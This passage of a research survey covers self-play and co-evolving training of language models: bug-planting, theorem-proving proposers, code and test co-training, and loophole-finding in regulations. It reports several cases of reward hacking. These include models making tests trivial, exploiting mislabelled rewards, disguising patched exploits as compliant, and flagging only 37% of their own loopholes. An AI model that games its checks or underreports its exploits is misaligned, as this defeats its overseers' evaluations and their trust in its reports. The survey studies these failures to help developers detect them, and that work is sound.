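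The bug-planting system adds many checks. The model explores a code repository, works out how to run its tests, and writes one patch that introduces a bug and another that weakens the tests so they miss it. The software confirms that the bug makes enough tests fail. It also restores each changed file separately and rejects the bug unless restoring each one makes at least one failing test pass. The solver then receives the broken code and a description of the missing tests. Its failed repairs can become new bugs for later attempts.

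Two of the precautions close loopholes on the solver's side. The software restores the original test files before grading, so the solver gains nothing by editing them, and it deletes the repository's history, which could reveal the fix. But the checks did not guarantee useful bugs. With a basic prompt, the model produced superficial one-line bugs that taught the solver little. Telling it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes worked better.

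*Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses similar filters for long tasks in software applications. It discards tasks that contain redundant steps or refer to objects the proposer never encountered, and it grades the solver by comparing the final state of the environment with a reference.

### Tasks and answers that satisfy the checker

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) measured how generated tasks change over a long training run. The models prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so an invalid proof gets no reward. A proposer writes practice problems related to unsolved problems from a set of 3,323 targets, and a solver attempts both the practice problems and the unsolved ones. A frozen model called the Guide scores each practice problem for relevance and clarity.

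Without the Guide, the proposer drifted toward long conclusions that joined many alternatives with "or". Eventually, more than 80% of its problems had alternatives in their conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. The supply of problems suitable for training the solver increased, which could easily have looked like progress, but the solver's estimated long-run solve rate on the targets was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% with the Guide. That 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which such estimates can vary.

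Bailey and colleagues also tried a frozen proposer, whose problems could not drift. The solver soon mastered them and solved fewer targets than it did with a learning proposer and no Guide. Learning therefore made the proposer more useful for training, but also let it exploit its reward. The researchers say they noticed this exploitation only because they trained for longer than earlier projects had.

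Adding a Guide did not remove the need for a human designer. Before the main experiments, the researchers did a long test run in which they read the generated problems, identified flaws and told the Guide to give lower scores to problems with those flaws.

Solvers can exploit a checker too. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) set up a zero-sum game in which a challenger earned more when a solver's answers scored badly. In some experiments the game degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". With one learned reward model as the checker, the solver answered most requests in Python code, even when this was clearly unhelpful. The researchers added a score for the quality of the exchange to both players' rewards, so the game was no longer zero-sum. They did not test whether a solver trained without a challenger would also have learned to answer in Python.

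Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had to patch one reward in *Hallucination Self-Play* more than once. A generator was meant to write answers that a source document did not support, and a detector was meant to spot them. The software labelled all of the generator's answers as unsupported and rewarded the generator more when the detector disagreed with that label, as long as the detector was right at least some of the time. The generator learned to write correct answers, which the software still labelled as unsupported.

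For example, suppose a document gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and the generator answers "1932". If the detector calls this answer supported in nine of ten attempts, the software counts those nine correct judgments as mistakes and gives the generator a reward of 0.9. The researchers then required each answer to either omit the correct answer or name something found in neither the question nor the document. The generator learned to give meaningless answers or refuse to answer, so the researchers also penalized those responses.

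The detector was frozen whenever the generator trained, so the generator did not need an opponent that was learning at the same time to find either exploit, even though the sequence of exploits and patches resembles an arms race.

A model that writes both programs and their tests can also earn reward by making the tests trivial. According to *Code-A1* (2026), such a model learns to do this if it can see the program when it writes the tests, because the reward for passing code offsets the penalty for weak tests. Training two separate models removes this incentive. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that if tests earn reward just because correct programs pass them, a test that checks only whether a program runs would earn full reward and catch almost no errors. Its training method therefore also rewards tests for failing incorrect programs, and uses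 existing tests to decide which programs are correct.

### Co-evolving environments and policies

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a language model write whole environments. One instance of the model designs levels as Python programs, and another writes Python policies to solve them. In each round, the environment designer proposes several changes to the latest level and keeps the version with the lowest success rate. The policy designer then proposes several changes to its latest policy and keeps the version that does best on that level. The levels include mazes with locked doors, a two-dimensional navigation game and simulated city driving.

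The system keeps old policies and mixes them to prevent forgetting, much as an opponent pool does. It chooses the mixture with the highest success rate on its worst past level. Suppose policy A solves one maze 100% of the time and another 20% of the time, while policy B solves them 40% and 90% of the time. Alone, A has a worst-case success rate of 20% and B has one of 40%. Using A in 38% of games and B in the rest gives about 63% on both mazes.

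In a town that had not appeared during training, the mixture completed 71% of drives, compared with 62% for the latest policy alone, though these figures average only two runs. Both succeeded every time on three standard maze tests. The model consistently failed when asked to write policies for the hardest levels without going through the easier ones. This shows that the sequence of levels mattered, but the researchers did not test a sequence written in advance, so we don't know whether it had to come from a rival.

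Sygkounas and colleagues did not count environment loopholes, but the game's incentives suggest that competition could remove some of them. If a generated maze accidentally let the agent walk through a locked door, policies that did so would succeed more often, and the environment designer would be less likely to choose that maze. The same incentive would favour faults that make a level impossible. The researchers prevent this by restricting the environment designer to functions that they wrote to keep levels solvable. The competition does not change this restriction.

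### Co-evolving agents and evaluators

Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test of success. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators of such work improve alongside the agents that produce it. Each agent is a program built around a language model, and a search process edits these programs and builds on the versions that score well.

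The search runs in periods called epochs. One fixed evaluator grades all the agents' work during each epoch. Meanwhile, the search develops challengers to that evaluator and tests them on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. A challenger replaces the evaluator at the end of the epoch only if it scores higher on these examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

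The researchers compared this system with the same kind of search using a fixed evaluator. On a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system's best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator search. Both searches used the benchmark's own tests, but the system with changing evaluators also used a code reviewer that learned.

The results for paper writing are harder to interpret. When the two systems had similar search budgets, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the system with changing evaluators, compared with 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator system. Acceptance rose with all four reviewers, three of which came from other systems, so the gain did not come only from tailoring papers to the system's own reviewer. But no human reviewed the papers, and language models may share preferences that human reviewers do not have.

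Results in proof writing show some sign of this problem. The best co-evolved agent averaged 4.33 out of 7 from a panel of three graders, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the co-evolved grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The agent also earned full marks less often, on 48.3% of proofs compared with 55.0%. The margins of error are wide enough that the two systems may be equally good, but an agent that had partly adapted to its own grader would produce this pattern.

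Training an evaluator only on labelled examples does not make it adapt to what the agents do. Iacob and colleagues brought the process closer to an arms race by saving AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator system had accepted AI-written papers between 1.42 and 1.91 times as often as human ones. A later reviewer accepted both at similar rates, between 29% and 32%, and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. However, half of the human papers in the dataset had actually been accepted, so the later reviewer was too strict with human papers as well.

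One of their experiments changed the task instead of the evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers gradually enlarged an obstacle in its path. They then tested whether the agents could write reward functions for jumping. Jumping emerged in all five searches with the changing task and in three of five with a fixed one. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a changing sequence of tasks can help even if no counterpart is learning alongside the agents.

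### Patching as a curriculum

In Liu and colleagues' study of simulated regulations, reinforcement learning outperformed the other search methods on real historical rules, but not on planted loopholes or in invented worlds. The researchers explain that each artificial set of rules centres on one planted weakness, so there is less to gain from searching further after finding it. Real regulations have several weaknesses that interact.

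In each training step, the model is given the rules, the scoring criteria and all patches so far, and writes a group of strategies. A strategy that violates a patch gets no reward. A valid strategy gets a base reward of 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group. The system then patches every loophole that succeeded.

This can work as a curriculum because each patch lowers the reward for the current strategy. If a model uses the same exploit in every attempt, the rewards are nearly equal, so training has little to reinforce. After a patch, attempts that repeat the exploit earn 0, while one that avoids it earns at least 0.5, so training can reinforce the alternative even if it is rare.

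Training on the patched historical rules also seems to have taught skills that transfer. The best version from that training found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in the planted and invented sets than models trained directly on those sets. This may overstate the advantage somewhat, since the researchers compared several versions and reported the best. The result would fit the idea that finding earlier loopholes can help a model find later ones, but the model may instead have benefited from training on richer rules, whether or not they were patched.

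The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 steps on five historical regulations.

| Regulation | Distinct loopholes found | Patches added | Step with the highest score | Known loopholes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

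Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 steps. Some later strategies kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changed only enough to comply with the wording of the patch. In these cases, the model learned from patching to make an exploit look compliant. The totals therefore probably include several versions of some weaknesses, much as Go attackers produced many variations on a ring of stones.

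Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by 20 delayed the model's first successful use of a loophole but had little effect on how many of the known loopholes it eventually found.

### Closing blind spots or sharing them

An evaluator that adapts could make open-ended training safer, because it can learn to reject an exploit as soon as agents start using it. A fixed evaluator keeps rewarding the exploit until a person notices. Hiders adapted in this way when they locked their boxes against surfers, as did the stricter reviewer of AI-written papers. *Code-A1* provides related evidence from programming. It trains a programming model against a second model that can read each program and write tests for its particular bugs. The programming model outperformed models trained on fixed human-written tests, but the experiment measured only programming ability and not how many loopholes remained.

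Two models that adapt to each other can settle on a shared error. *CoSPlay* (2026) describes this risk for a system that generates programs and tests together. If every program treated all years divisible by four as leap years, and most of the tests made the same mistake, every program would fail a test that correctly says 1900 was not a leap year, so the test would look faulty. *CoSPlay* therefore avoids automatically deleting a test just because no program passes it.

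A system can also reinforce errors by treating the majority vote as the correct answer, as R-Zero does. If a model gives the same wrong answer in six of ten attempts and the right answer in three, the vote selects the wrong answer and training makes it more common. Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in human data. With 1% and 5% of a 232,000-example dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1 and 56.7 over nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero.

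An evaluator's feedback can become less reliable even as the evaluator improves. In *J-Zero* (2026), a challenger, a solver and a judge train together, and the system itself labels which of two answers is better. An outside model agreed with 87.9% of these labels at first and about 66% later. The researchers attribute the decline to harder tasks, on which the two answers were closer in quality. The judge still improved on an independent benchmark.

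In PAIRED, a method from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), an adversary designs environments and receives more reward the further one agent, the antagonist, outscores another, the protagonist. Dharna and colleagues report that in a robotics experiment the adversary appeared to tell the agents apart and colluded with the antagonist, making its task easier and applying stronger forces to the protagonist. The researchers never fully established how it did this.

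Whether an adaptive evaluator closes blind spots therefore seems to depend on where its reward comes from. It has an incentive to correct errors that the agents share if its reward is based on human labels or the results of running code, but it may have none if it is rewarded for agreeing with the agents or for helping one of them win.

### What developers can do

Developers should keep some checks that the agents never train against. Iacob and colleagues divide their data into three parts. Agents can learn from results on the first, the system uses the second to select agents and evaluators, and the researchers use the third only after the search ends. The third part matters because selection can also favour an evaluator that was merely lucky. If every estimated score is within three percentage points of the true one, the evaluator with the highest estimate could be up to six points worse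 than the one it replaces.

A single held-out score can also fail to show where a problem comes from. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recommends separately measuring the model's ability, the accuracy of the feedback and the quality of the generated tasks. Asking the model to report its own exploits is a poor substitute. When Liu and colleagues tried this, their model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. This is a particular concern for reasoning models, since reinforcement learning for reasoning tends to make models use exploits more often.

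People should also inspect the agents' behaviour after each change of strategy, even if the reward is rising. Simple statistics can show when to look. In the experiments described here, warning signs included longer problems, more conclusions containing "or", a sudden preference for Python, and more refusals. Developers should save examples from the whole run, because an opponent may neutralise a loophole before training ends. After a patch, someone should check whether the agents have abandoned the exploit or only changed how it looks.

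Testing should continue after progress seems to have stopped. Seekers began surfing about 270 million episodes after the previous new strategy, and Liu and colleagues' model was still finding loopholes long after most of its scores had peaked. Developers can't wait until no loopholes are left, but they can estimate how common the unknown ones are. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen attempts and find no new exploit, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts contain one they would recognize (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That estimate applies only to the version tested, so reviewers need a new sample after further training.
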